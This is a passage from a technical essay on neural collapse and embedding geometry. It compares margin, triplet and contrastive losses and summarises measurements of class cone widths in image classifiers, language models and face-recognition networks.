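This gives cos θ = 0.216, or an angle of 77.5 degrees. Without a margin, the network assigns 99 per cent probability to a class when the embedding is only 12.5 degrees closer to that class's weight vector than a random direction would typically be. With ArcFace's margin of 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees), θ + 28.6 degrees must equal 77.5 degrees, so θ must be 48.9 degrees. With CosFace's margin set to 0.35, θ must be 55.6 degrees.

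The gain is clearer for pairs of photographs. If two embeddings of the same class each lie 77.5 degrees from its centre, in independent directions, they are typically 87 degrees apart, which is hardly distinguishable from the 90 degrees between photographs of different people. If each lies 48.9 degrees from the centre, they are typically about 64 degrees apart.

The calculation assumes that every rival is at exactly 90 degrees. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the average angle stays close to 90 degrees throughout training, but the sum of exponentials depends heavily on the nearest rivals. A single rival at 80 degrees adds about 67,000 to the sum, more than all the others together. Zhang, Herdade and colleagues estimate that if the rivals point in random directions in d dimensions, the sum grows by a factor of exp(s²/2d). Here that factor is exp(4), or about 55, which lowers the angle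 required for 99 per cent to roughly 74 degrees without the margin and 45 degrees with it. A lookalike has a much larger effect. If it is 60 degrees from the embedding, the required angle is 55 degrees without the margin and 26 degrees with it.

The loss also keeps pulling embeddings towards their class centre after the probability passes 99 per cent. The slope of the ArcFace loss with respect to the angle is (1 − p_a) s sin(θ + m), so a large s keeps it noticeable for a while. In the example with rivals at 90 degrees, narrowing the angle by about four more degrees raises the probability to 99.99 per cent and cuts the slope by a factor of 100. Zhang, Herdade and colleagues expect embeddings to settle near the angle where the slope vanishes, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cone is at its edge. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, ArcFace training ended at around 30 degrees.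 This is narrower than the calculation gives, probably in part because some rivals were closer than 90 degrees.

When the weight vectors form a simplex, the ideal position for an embedding is exactly on its class's weight vector, with or without a margin. The margin only changes how close the embedding must get before the pull toward that vector becomes negligible.

This may explain an odd result in the ArcFace paper. On a test that pairs frontal photographs with profiles, normalised softmax without a margin reached only 89.79 per cent, below both plain softmax (94.39) and ArcFace (95.56). Normalising stops the network from lengthening embeddings, but at s = 64 it also lets the pull fade very early. *IntraLoss* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) used s = 30 on a similar number of people. At that scale, reaching 99 per cent probability requires an angle of about 63 degrees or less even without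 a margin, and normalised softmax beat plain softmax on the same test, by 89.47 per cent to 85.51. The two papers used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Losses on pairs, triplets and centres

Other losses gather a class by comparing samples directly or by pulling them towards an average.

| Loss | What it pulls together | Is a collapsed class optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | A sample and the average of its class | Yes, if another loss keeps the classes apart |
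| Contrastive loss | Every pair from the same class | Yes |
| Triplet loss | Same-class pairs that are not yet closer than different-class pairs by a margin | Yes, but with clean labels wide classes are too |
| Supervised contrastive loss | A sample and all others of its class | Yes |
| Self-supervised contrastive loss | Altered copies of one image | No |

Centre loss adds the squared distance between an embedding and its class average to the softmax loss. This distance term would be useless on its own, because the network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Jiang and colleagues noted the same problem with their own term, which also only pulls embeddings together. When they trained with that term alone, all the classes gradually merged.

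The contrastive loss for a same-class pair is the squared distance D between the two embeddings. For a pair from different classes, it is the larger of α − D and zero, where α is the required separation. The total loss over all pairs reaches zero only if every same-class distance is zero.

The triplet loss compares an anchor image with another of the same class (the positive) and one of a different class (the negative):

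loss = max(D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α, 0)

The triplet loss can be zero even when classes are wide. Suppose the class centres are perpendicular and each sample lies 30 degrees from its centre, in an independent direction. The squared distance between samples is then typically 0.5 within a class and 2 between classes. With a margin of α = 1, almost every triplet has zero loss, so training does little to tighten the cones further.

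Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* that this freedom disappears when labels are partly random. A label error can swap the positive and the negative in a triplet, and the loss on the swapped triplet falls as the gap between the two distances shrinks. Correctly labelled triplets are more common, so the expected loss is lowest when the gap is exactly α. If the gap is α for every triplet, each member of a class is equally far from all the others, which is possible for a large class only if it shrinks to a point.

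Training on triplets also takes a lot of computation. A training set of 10,000 people with 50 photographs each contains about 12 trillion triplets, so which ones are used matters a great deal. A margin softmax loss instead compares each photograph with 10,000 weight vectors.

The supervised contrastive loss resembles the softmax loss, but it compares each sample with the other samples in the batch instead of with class weight vectors. Minimizing it raises the probability that each sample is matched with others of its class. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that at the optimum each class collapses to one corner of a simplex, provided the space has enough dimensions. Unlike in softmax training, the embeddings form this simplex before any classifier is trained. The weight vectors of a linear classifier trained on them afterwards align with the corners.

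Self-supervised losses don't use labels, so they have no classes to collapse. Contrastive ones treat two altered copies of one image, such as different crops, as the only matching pair and push all other images away, including those of the same class. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) defines the opposite extreme to class collapse, where a class's inputs cover the whole sphere evenly. The self-supervised loss would allow this if the network could place images anywhere. Any clustering by class has to come from the network giving similar embeddings to images that look alike.

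Even so, the two losses can be close in value, because with 1,000 equally common classes, only about one in 1,000 of the images pushed away shares the anchor's class. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares the self-supervised loss with a supervised version and proves that the supervised optimum is again a simplex of collapsed classes. But a small difference in loss doesn't mean that the self-supervised optimum is also collapsed.

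### When tighter cones stop helping

Zhang, Herdade and colleagues found that narrower cones are not always better. When they raised SphereFace's m above 1.35, the angle between samples and their weight vectors kept shrinking, but accuracy dropped sharply. They also tried a margin that multiplies the cosine by a number below 1, and its best setting greatly improved accuracy with little change in that angle. They conjecture that the best margin makes the pull on a sample vanish at half the angle to the nearest rival class. For 85,742 people in 512 dimensions, they predict that the nearest rival is 78.6 degrees away, so the pull should vanish at about 39 degrees. They have no full explanation for why this should be optimal.

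Large margins can also make training fail. In the worked example, a margin of 1 radian would put the 99 per cent angle at 20 degrees, which is too strict for many photographs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CosFace's accuracy levelled off at m = 0.35, and training stopped converging above m = 0.45.

Multiplied margins can also cause what Zhang, Herdade and colleagues call polar collapse, where all the embeddings gather at one point on the sphere and all the weight vectors at the opposite point. Suppose m = 1.8, the cosine is not corrected, and an embedding is 180 degrees from every weight vector. The margin multiplies the correct-class angle to 324°, which gives a cosine of 0.81, while the other classes get −1. The loss is then almost zero, even though every face has the same embedding. Treating negative cosines for the other classes as zero prevents this. CosFace doesn't have this problem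 because it subtracts a constant from the correct-class score, which can only lower it.

Mislabelled photographs are a more common problem. A photograph filed under the wrong name may be 75 degrees from that name's weight vector. Without a margin, the loss in the worked example would barely pull on it, but with ArcFace's margin the loss keeps pulling it towards the vector. The network then has to distort the features it uses for everyone else, or memorise the error. Large web collections contain many such errors. In the later journal version of *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021) cite estimates that about half the labels in one collection of 10 million photographs are wrong.

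Blurred or badly lit photographs can be hard to classify even when they are correctly labelled. They tend to have short embeddings, and normalisation divides by this length, which magnifies the gradient. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) describes this as an advantage because training gives more weight to poor images. It is less helpful if the face is unrecognisable. Two later losses, MagFace and AdaFace, use the embedding's length before normalisation as a sign of image quality and adjust the margin to it.

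Jiang and colleagues also object that margins compress a class unevenly. The pull on an embedding depends on which rival classes are nearby, so it fades at different distances from the centre in different directions. A margin moves the boundary where the pull fades closer to the centre but keeps its irregular shape, and the unevenness is worse for cosine margins than for angular ones. They showed this with ten classes in three dimensions. In 512 dimensions, most rival classes lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so the unevenness may be milder.

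Their remedy adds a pull that continues after the softmax pull has faded. In 512 dimensions, it raised accuracy on the frontal-to-profile test from 89.47 to 93.16 per cent for a network without a margin, but only from 93.19 to 93.90 per cent for one with a cosine margin. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having the same effect as a margin, rather than from evening out the shape.

### Several centres for one class

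A class can also contain distinct kinds of image, and a single centre forces them together. Levi and colleagues trained a network on digits labelled only as odd or even. The triplet loss made different digits overlap in feature space, which worsened retrieval of digits the network had not seen. They fixed this by pulling each sample only towards its nearest neighbour of the same class.

Sub-center ArcFace applies a similar idea to mislabelled faces. In the journal version of their paper, Deng and colleagues give each person K weight vectors, called sub-centres, instead of one. The angle to class j becomes

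θ_j = arccos(max over k of w_jk · x)

where both vectors have length one, and the rest of the loss is unchanged. A photograph now needs to be close to only one of its class's sub-centres. Most correct photographs gather around one dominant sub-centre, while strangers and unusual poses end up around the others and no longer distort the main cluster.

Deng and colleagues tested this with K = 3 on the collection of 10 million photographs, using a cleaned version of it to judge which labels were right. Wrongly labelled images made up 38.47 per cent of the whole collection, and those in dominant clusters made up 12.40 per cent of it, which Deng and colleagues describe as a cut to around one third. Within the dominant clusters, about 18 per cent of the images were wrongly labelled.

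The method also makes classes less compact. About 7 per cent of the correctly labelled photographs fell outside the dominant clusters, and because the method doesn't require a person's sub-centres to be close together, they can even be perpendicular. Such a person has several cones instead of one, which is bad for verification if a frontal photograph falls in one and a profile in another. Deng and colleagues therefore use the sub-centres mainly to clean the data. Once the network is good enough, they keep only each person's dominant sub-centre, discard photographs beyond a fixed angle from it (between 70 and 80 degrees), and train an ordinary ArcFace network from scratch on the rest.

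Zheng's ExpFace tries to deal with wrong labels in a single training run, by varying the margin with the angle. A stranger filed under someone's name tends to end up far from every weight vector. If one person's photographs are split between two names, they end up close to both. Correct photographs mostly lie between these extremes in their angles to their own and rival vectors. ExpFace therefore uses the score

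s cos[π (θ/π)^m]

with θ in radians and m below 1. With m = 0.7, for example, the loss treats an angle of 45 degrees as 68, but an angle of 170 degrees as only 173. Zheng reports better results than earlier losses on standard face tests. The method relies on the angle to tell wrong labels from hard but correct photographs, and a profile view can be as far from its class centre as a stranger's face.

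## Training experiments on image classifiers and language models

Neural collapse began as an experimental finding by Papyan and colleagues, and most of the proofs came later.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on each of seven image collections. Four of the collections have small images in ten classes: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The others are STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The networks were VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, a residual network; and DenseNet, which feeds each layer's output to later layers as well as the next one.

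The team used the same number of training images for every class, cutting ImageNet to 600 per class. They never randomly cropped or flipped the images, so the network saw exactly the same ones in every epoch (a full pass through the training data). Training used the softmax loss with weight decay and lasted 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet. The team trained 480 networks with different learning rates and, for each of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, kept the one with the lowest final test error. They defined the terminal phase as starting at 99.9 per cent training accuracy (99.6 for ImageNet), because wrong labels can make 100 per cent unattainable.

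| Property | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Spread within classes | Trace of Σ_W Σ_B†, divided by the number of classes |
| Equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average |
| Widest equal angles | Average distance of the pairwise cosines from −1/(K − 1), and their standard deviation |
| Alignment | Squared distance between the matrix of class weight vectors and that of centred class means, each scaled to length one |
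| Nearest-mean rule | Share of test images for which the network does not pick the nearest class mean |

Here Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudoinverse, which exists even for matrices without full rank. All these measures are zero at full collapse. They fell during training and kept falling after the training error reached zero. Only the nearest-mean test used images from outside the training set.

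How far the spread fell depended heavily on the dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) estimates from the published curves that it ended near 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. So the result that gave neural collapse its name was nearly complete on MNIST but far from complete on ImageNet, the hardest task.

Test accuracy rose between the point where training error reached zero and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, and the median change over all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet's accuracy dropped from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent. The learning rate fell tenfold twice during each run, which could account for some of the gains.

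### How narrow the training cones become

Later papers often use a simpler ratio, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance of the class means. Its square root is roughly the tangent of the angle between a typical sample and its class mean, as seen from the global mean. Readers can therefore use published ratios to estimate cone widths.

| Variance within classes / variance between class means | Typical angle from sample to class mean |
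|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2° |
| 0.01 | 6° |
| 0.02 | 8° |
| 0.076 | 15° |
| 1 | 45° |

The 2020 measure doesn't convert to a cone angle as directly. It counts within-class spread only in directions along which the class means differ, and gives the most weight to the directions where they differ least. A value above 1 on ImageNet therefore doesn't necessarily mean 45-degree cones, and features can still spread in the ignored directions when the value is tiny.

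*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* also gives a more direct measure, the spread of a class divided by the length of its mean embedding. This ratio is 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.3285 for ImageNet, where the figure comes from a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues. The corresponding angles between a sample and its centroid are 0.04 and 18 degrees, so two ImageNet photographs of the same class would typically be about 25 degrees apart. These angles are measured from the origin, so any component shared by all the classes makes them smaller. The paper attributes the remaining width to the difficulty of the task and to stopping training early and randomly altering the training images, two common practices that the 2020 experiments avoided.

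The loss and the optimiser affect clustering even on easy data. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with the softmax loss and the Adam optimiser for 600 epochs. It classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, yet the variance ratio never fell below 0.076. Switching to squared error after 200 epochs brought the ratio below 0.01 in networks with ReLU units. In shallow networks and those with smoother activation functions, the ratio levelled off at 0.03 to 0.08.

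Squared error gives each score a fixed target, so lengthening the embeddings can't keep reducing the error. When Rupa multiplied the embeddings by 0.3 or by 3 partway through training, their average length returned to the same value.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also used squared error, on fully connected networks with six hidden layers. Within-class spread fell by two to three orders of magnitude, and the share of training images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule fell from about 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But within-class variability rose when measured with tools from topology, which describe shape rather than size. A cluster may therefore keep a complicated internal structure as it shrinks.

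### Different losses on the same images

In *Angular Learning*, Wu and Wang (2019) compared four losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same network for every loss on a given dataset. The losses were softmax, centre loss, ArcFace and one of their own, in which the score falls linearly with the angle between an embedding and its weight vector. Unlike the gradient of a cosine, the gradient of this score doesn't shrink as the angle approaches zero.

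The table converts their angles from radians. The test errors are averages over five runs with randomly cropped and flipped training images.

| Data and loss | Between class weight vectors | Between class centres | From weight vector to class centre | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 72.6° | 93.8° | 52.1° | 5.73% |
| CIFAR-10, centre loss | 84.5° | 94.1° | 32.1° | 5.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ArcFace | 96.4° | 96.4° | 0.1° | 5.34% |
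| CIFAR-10, angular loss | 96.4° | 96.4° | 0.2° | 5.23% |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 89.8° | 89.7° | 23.2° | 25.64% |
| CIFAR-100, centre loss | 90.0° | 89.4° | 19.9° | 25.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ArcFace | omitted | omitted | 0.6° | 25.56% |
| CIFAR-100, angular loss | 88.3° | 88.2° | 1.7° | 24.29% |

On CIFAR-10, ArcFace and the angular loss come within a tenth of a degree of the simplex angle, 96.4 degrees, which is the largest angle at which ten directions can be equally separated. The softmax network's class centres also come close to this angle, but its weight vectors do not. Part of the 52-degree gap between each weight vector and its class centre may be harmless. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, so it does not affect the softmax loss. A shared vector large enough to bring the weight vectors to 72.6 degrees apart would turn each of them about 37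 degrees away from its class centre.

The published ArcFace angles between classes on CIFAR-100 are about 93 degrees, which is impossible because the average angle among 100 directions can't exceed 90.9 degrees. I have left them out, and I would treat the remaining ArcFace angle for that dataset with some caution too.

Wu and Wang suspected that ArcFace's tiny angles meant overfitting, because a strict margin also forces mislabelled or unusual images into the centre of a class. Their results give little support for this. The angle is between a class's weight vector and the class's centre, so it can be near zero even if the samples are widely scattered around that centre. Their own loss produced angles almost as small on CIFAR-10 and had the lowest error. ArcFace also did no worse than softmax on either dataset, although on CIFAR-100 the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

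*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* varied margins and compactness separately, with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the softmax loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Same margin for every class | 70.6% |
| Larger margins for classes with longer embeddings | 72.8% |
| Penalty on any distance between same-class images | 71.6% |
| Penalty only on distances above an allowance | 72.3% |
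| Class-specific margins, and penalty with an allowance | 73.9% |

Pulling same-class images together in feature space helped, but it helped more when the cluster kept some width. This is closer to direct evidence for Wu and Wang's worry than their own table is, though a difference of 0.7 points on one network is weak evidence.

### New images spread more than training images

All the angles and ratios so far describe training images, which the network's weights were adjusted to fit. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements on test images. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five of the datasets from the 2020 study until the training loss was below 0.00001. Within-class spread never became negligible on the test images and stayed much larger than on the training images. A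 few networks, mainly VGGs, kept noticeable spread even on the training images.

Hui and colleagues tested whether new images land on one of the class points, even if it is sometimes the wrong one. They grouped the test embeddings into K clusters without using the labels. The spread around those cluster centres was smaller, but it still didn't vanish.

They also argue that full collapse on new images is implausible. If it happened for training sets of every size, a network trained on ten images would send every new image to the point for its correct class, and so would classify as well as any method could.

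The test error rate alone gives a lower bound on how widely test images spread around their class means. Suppose ten class means form a simplex and the network picks the nearest one. If each centred mean has length 1, any two means are 1.49 apart, so a misclassified image must be at least 0.745 from the mean of its own class, a squared distance of at least 0.56. The ResNet that Papyan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 10.56 per cent of test images, so the variance ratio measured around the training means must be at least 0.06, even if every other test image were exactly at its class mean. For their MNIST ResNet, which misclassified 0.29 per cent, the lower bound is 0.0016, more than ten times the training value read from the 2020 curves.

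More training data narrows the test cones. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that test spread fell as the training set grew. Training spread rose, probably because they stopped each run at a similar loss and a larger set takes longer to collapse. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound consistent with this pattern, in which the gap between within-class variance in the training images and in the whole population shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of images per class. Four times as many images per class would halve the bound, though the actual gap may be far below it.

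The gap is also smaller after ordinary training, for the less encouraging reason that the training inputs haven't collapsed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studied a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and celebrities, and the language network BERT-Base on online comments and sentence pairs. With standard training lengths, it found no strong sign of collapse on any of the four datasets, and the spread of held-out inputs was within a factor of ten of the spread of training inputs.

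A tight cluster of training images is poor evidence that new photographs will cluster tightly or that the network will classify them accurately. Kothapalli describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which ResNet-18 networks trained with three optimisers all showed neural collapse on the training images but performed differently on test images.

### Transformers and equilibrium models

The 2020 networks were all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, vision transformers collapsed more as they got deeper, as did transformers trained on film reviews.

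These training runs were unusual, however, because the networks had a width of only 64 and trained for 5,000 epochs, more than ten times as many as Papyan and colleagues used. Some of the language runs were unstable, and the published results include only the runs that converged. These results show that transformers can collapse when each input has one correct label, but they provide little evidence of how far a transformer collapses with a normal amount of training.

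A deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with a single layer that it applies repeatedly until the output stops changing. In *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective*, Sun and Shi (2024) converted the last block of a ResNet-18 in this way and compared the resulting network with the ordinary one. When all classes were equally common, the two networks showed similar degrees of neural collapse and reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (93.23 per cent for the equilibrium model and 93.05 per cent for the ordinary network).

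The equilibrium model and the ordinary network differed more when some classes were rare. In one test, three CIFAR-10 classes had 5,000 training images each and the other seven had 50. Within-class spread behaved similarly in the two networks when classes were unbalanced, but the equilibrium model's class means were closer to a simplex and better aligned with their weight vectors. The equilibrium model classified 8.83 per cent of test images from the rare classes correctly, against 6.64 per cent for the ordinary network. Both figures are below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, so the rare classes still merged in both networks.

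Sun and Shi stopped training after 100 epochs because the repeated layer became unstable with longer training. Their networks may not have reached the terminal phase, so the comparison is better evidence about the early stages of collapse than about its end state.

### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is also a classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. Its final linear layer scores every token using an embedding of the text so far. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that this task meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse.

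They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories that uses 29,233 different tokens. The widest model had 1,024 embedding dimensions, which allows a simplex of at most 1,025 classes. The classes are also very unbalanced. A token has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle to shrinking each class to its own point. Over half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and in about three quarters of those the next token is a comma. The model computes a single embedding for those four words, but it belongs to the comma class in some stories and to other classes in the rest. Classes that share an embedding can't shrink to separate points, however long the model trains.

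Language models usually see their training data only a few times, and they could not reach zero error even with more training because the labels are ambiguous. Wu and Papyan trained models with 30 combinations of width and depth, from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, for one, three or ten epochs.

Even so, several of the measures moved towards collapse as the models grew. Within-class variability fell with size, longer training and stronger weight decay, and increasing width reduced it more than increasing depth. The final layer's prediction also matched the nearest class mean more often. The average cosine between centred class means dropped to about 0.001, so the means were nearly perpendicular on average. However, the cosines varied more from pair to pair, which suggests that some pairs of tokens stayed close together while most moved apart. The weight vectors did not become consistently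 better aligned with the class means.

The measure behind the drop in variability depends on scale. For each pair of classes, Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the squared distance between the class means, then divided by the squared distance again to give more weight to pairs that are close together. Doubling the length of every embedding would cut the result to a quarter without changing any angles. The class means did get longer with width and training, so some of the apparent tightening may come from that growth. Doubling every embedding wouldn't affect agreement with the nearest mean, since all the distances would double.

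Larger models also predict better, so a link between collapse and accuracy could reflect size alone. To check, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data. Among these copies, within-class variability accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in validation loss, with a p-value of 0.0485. With seven measures tested, a result that close to 0.05 could easily be chance. The evidence was much stronger for nearest-mean agreement and for how evenly the class means spread over the sphere, which each accounted for about 49 per cent.

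### When every class shares one cone

Researchers usually call it anisotropy when all of a language model's embeddings crowd around one direction. This can look like tight clustering because two inputs of the same class have high cosine similarity, but so do two inputs of different classes.

The two effects are easy to tell apart by splitting each embedding into

x = global mean + centred class mean + individual departure

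Let these parts have lengths g, r and e, and suppose they are perpendicular to one another. With many classes, the centred means of different classes are nearly perpendicular as well. Two samples of the same class share the first two parts, so their cosine is

(g² + r²) / (g² + r² + e²)

Two samples from different classes share only the global mean, so their cosine similarity is g² / (g² + r² + e²). Subtracting the global mean from every embedding sets g to zero in both formulas.

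| Lengths (g, r, e) | Same class, before | Different classes, before | Same class, after | Different classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cone only (3, 0, 1) | 26° | 26° | 90° | 90° |
| Class cones only (0, 3, 1) | 26° | 90° | 26° | 90° |
| Both (3, 3, 1) | 19° | 62° | 26° | 90° |

The first two rows have the same angle between same-class samples, so that angle alone can't distinguish anisotropy from class cones. Subtraction removes the shared cone and leaves the class cones. In the last row, the class cones widen because the shared component had made them look narrower.

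Wu and Papyan use this point to explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. An earlier study of word embeddings found that within-class spread grew with depth relative to between-class spread, the opposite of collapse. That study had not subtracted the global mean, so its numbers are not comparable with measures of neural collapse.

The choice of mean matters when classes are unbalanced. Wu and Papyan averaged the class means, which gives each distinct token equal weight. An average over all the text in TinyStories would mainly reflect the most common tokens.

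A shared component can also be useful to a language model. The language models in these experiments do not add a constant to each token's score, but if every embedding contains the same vector g, the score of token k always includes w_k · g, which works as a constant. Training could use this term to give common tokens a higher score in every context. The shared cone would then carry information about how frequent each token is, but not about which token comes next in a particular text.

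Subtracting the mean removes only what all the embeddings have in common. If they also vary strongly along one direction unrelated to class, many pairs will still be nearly parallel or nearly opposite after centring. The same-class angles therefore still need to be compared with the different-class angles.

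## Measurements on face recognition networks

Open-set verification works only if photographs of a person who wasn't in the training set, and so has no class weight vector, also form a cone. The network must have learned from other people which differences between photographs to ignore. This is a harder test than clustering new images of known classes, and the neural collapse theorems don't cover people outside the training set.

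### How wide ArcFace's training cones are

Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CASIA-WebFace, which has half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, and measured the angles that different loss functions produced. During ArcFace training, the angle between an embedding and the weight vector for its class fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

The table gives averages for the finished networks on the training photographs. The "pull" and "push" losses each add a term to normalised softmax. The "pull" term penalises the angle between each embedding and its own weight vector, and the "push" term rewards larger angles between weight vectors. "Nearest" means the angle to the closest other person, averaged over everyone. The triplet loss has no weight vectors.

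| Loss | Weight vector to own class centre | Weight vector to nearest other | Photograph to own class centre | Class centre to nearest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 44.26° | 69.66° | 50.50° | 59.23° |
| With pull | 8.83° | 31.34° | 17.50° | 24.07° |
| With push | 46.85° | 75.66° | 52.74° | 62.40° |
| Triplet | – | – | 41.19° | 50.23° |
| ArcFace | 14.29° | 71.61° | 38.45° | 65.83° |

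With normalised softmax, a class's weight vector is 44.26 degrees from the centre of its embeddings, so the weight vectors are a poor guide to where the classes are. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend using the embedding centres to judge the spacing of classes. ArcFace reduces the angle between weight vector and centre to 14.29 degrees.

ArcFace's average angle of 38.45 degrees between embeddings and their class centre doesn't fit well with the 30 degrees between embeddings and their weight vector at the end of training. A class's centre is the direction closest to its embeddings on average, so the angle to the weight vector should be larger. If the 14-degree offset between the centre and the weight vector is at right angles to the photographs' deviations from the centre, a typical photograph is about 41 degrees from its weight vector. The 30 degrees may come from a different run, or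 be a rough reading of a curve. The 41 degrees is closer to the 45 degrees that the worked example with random rivals gave for ArcFace's margin. Without a margin, the same calculation gives 63 degrees from the table, against 74 in the worked example.

Either way, these classes are far from collapsed. Two training photographs of one person are typically about 52 degrees apart with ArcFace.

The centres are also closer together than random directions. Each of 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions is typically about 80 degrees from its nearest neighbour, but ArcFace's class centres average 66 degrees. Deng and colleagues argue that 512 dimensions have room for 100 million people, using a formula for randomly placed centres in which the angle to the nearest centre shrinks only as the number of people to the power −2/511. The space may well be large enough, but real networks don't spread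 their centres evenly through it.

### Cones for people the network has never seen

Deng and colleagues repeated the measurements on LFW after removing people who appeared in both the training and test sets. The ratio in this table is the angle to the nearest other centre divided by the angle from a photograph to its own centre.

| Loss | Photograph to own centre | Centre to nearest other | Ratio | LFW accuracy |
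|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 33.97° | 65.60° | 1.93 | 98.56% |
| With pull | 12.94° | 26.28° | 2.03 | 98.75% |
| With push | 35.38° | 67.90° | 1.92 | 98.68% |
| Triplet | 27.42° | 55.94° | 2.04 | 98.98% |
| ArcFace | 28.05° | 66.55° | 2.37 | 99.53% |

Photographs of people who were not in the training set also form cones, and with every loss these cones look narrower than the training cones. They probably look narrower only because LFW has an average of 2.3 photographs per person, against about 50 in CASIA-WebFace. Each person's centre is estimated by averaging their photographs, so when there are few, each one shifts the centre considerably towards itself. Two photographs that are each 38 degrees from a person's true centre, in independent directions, are only 26 degrees from their own average, and a single photograph is at an angle of zero.

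This bias affects all five losses, so comparing them is safer. The pull loss gives cones less than half as wide as ArcFace's but lower accuracy, because it also draws different people together. Accuracy tracks the ratio much better than it tracks width. Ranking the losses by ratio gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except for the bottom two. Their ratios are almost equal, and their accuracies differ by about seven of LFW's 6,000 pairs. Five losses on one test can't establish a rule, but they show that narrower cones don't always come with higher accuracy.

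A fair comparison of known and unknown people should draw both groups from the same source. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 networks on parts of a collection with 205,990 people and held out some of the others for comparison. They varied network size, margin loss, training time and the number of people in training. They then measured how often a randomly chosen training person had a tighter cluster than a randomly chosen held-out person, which would be half the time if training made no difference.

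| People in training | How often the training person's cluster is tighter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99–100% |
| 10,000 | 98–99% |
| 50,000 | 79–86% |
| 100,000 | 64–73% |

These figures come from networks trained for 40 epochs, using the best of four tightness measures for each network. Longer training widened the gap between known and unknown people, while the choice of margin loss and network size had little effect.

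A network trained on 1,000 people forms tight cones for them but poor ones for other people. A ResNet-34 trained with ArcFace on 1,000 people had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common) of 34.6 per cent on RFW, a test set of faces from four racial groups. Training on all 205,990 people reduced it to 2.8 per cent. Cones that generalise to new people therefore depend mainly on training with many different people, and the loss function can't make up for having too few.

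Öztürk and Marcel's results also show why comparisons across collections mislead. For a ResNet-50 with ArcFace, they scored how well the average cosine between a person's photographs separated training people from LFW people. The score was 0.92 after training on 10,000 people, fell to 0.50 (chance) at 50,000, and rose to 0.76 with the full collection. The score counts a difference in either direction, so the later rise probably means that LFW's people had become the tighter group.

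### Overlapping angles and verification errors

Verification compares two photographs, so the angle between them bears more directly on its errors than the angle from each to a centre. Zehavi and colleagues plotted these pairwise angles for FaceNet on LFW and on SLLFW, a harder version whose different-person pairs look alike. On LFW, the same-person and different-person angles form two groups with a small overlap. On SLLFW, the overlap is larger because the different-person angles are smaller. The best threshold is also smaller, so it rejects more same-person pairs.

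| Training data | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on SLLFW |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 99.35% | 94.85% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 98.30% | 92.75% |

The VGGFace2 model's error rate is eight times as high on SLLFW as on LFW. SLLFW compares people whose cones are close together.

If people's centres were placed at random, picking lookalikes would make less difference, because even the closest of several thousand strangers would be about 80 degrees away. SLLFW's pairs were also chosen with a different network from FaceNet, so the two networks must agree to some extent on who looks like whom, which they wouldn't if the centres were random.

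In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured average distances on LFW for five networks. The table converts these distances to angles, on the assumption that FaceNet's embeddings have length one.

| Network | Same person | Different people | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet-18 | 48° | 89.7° | 99.74% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-50 | 45° | 89.8° | 99.91% |
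| AdaFace, ResNet-18 | 51° | 89.7° | 99.53% |
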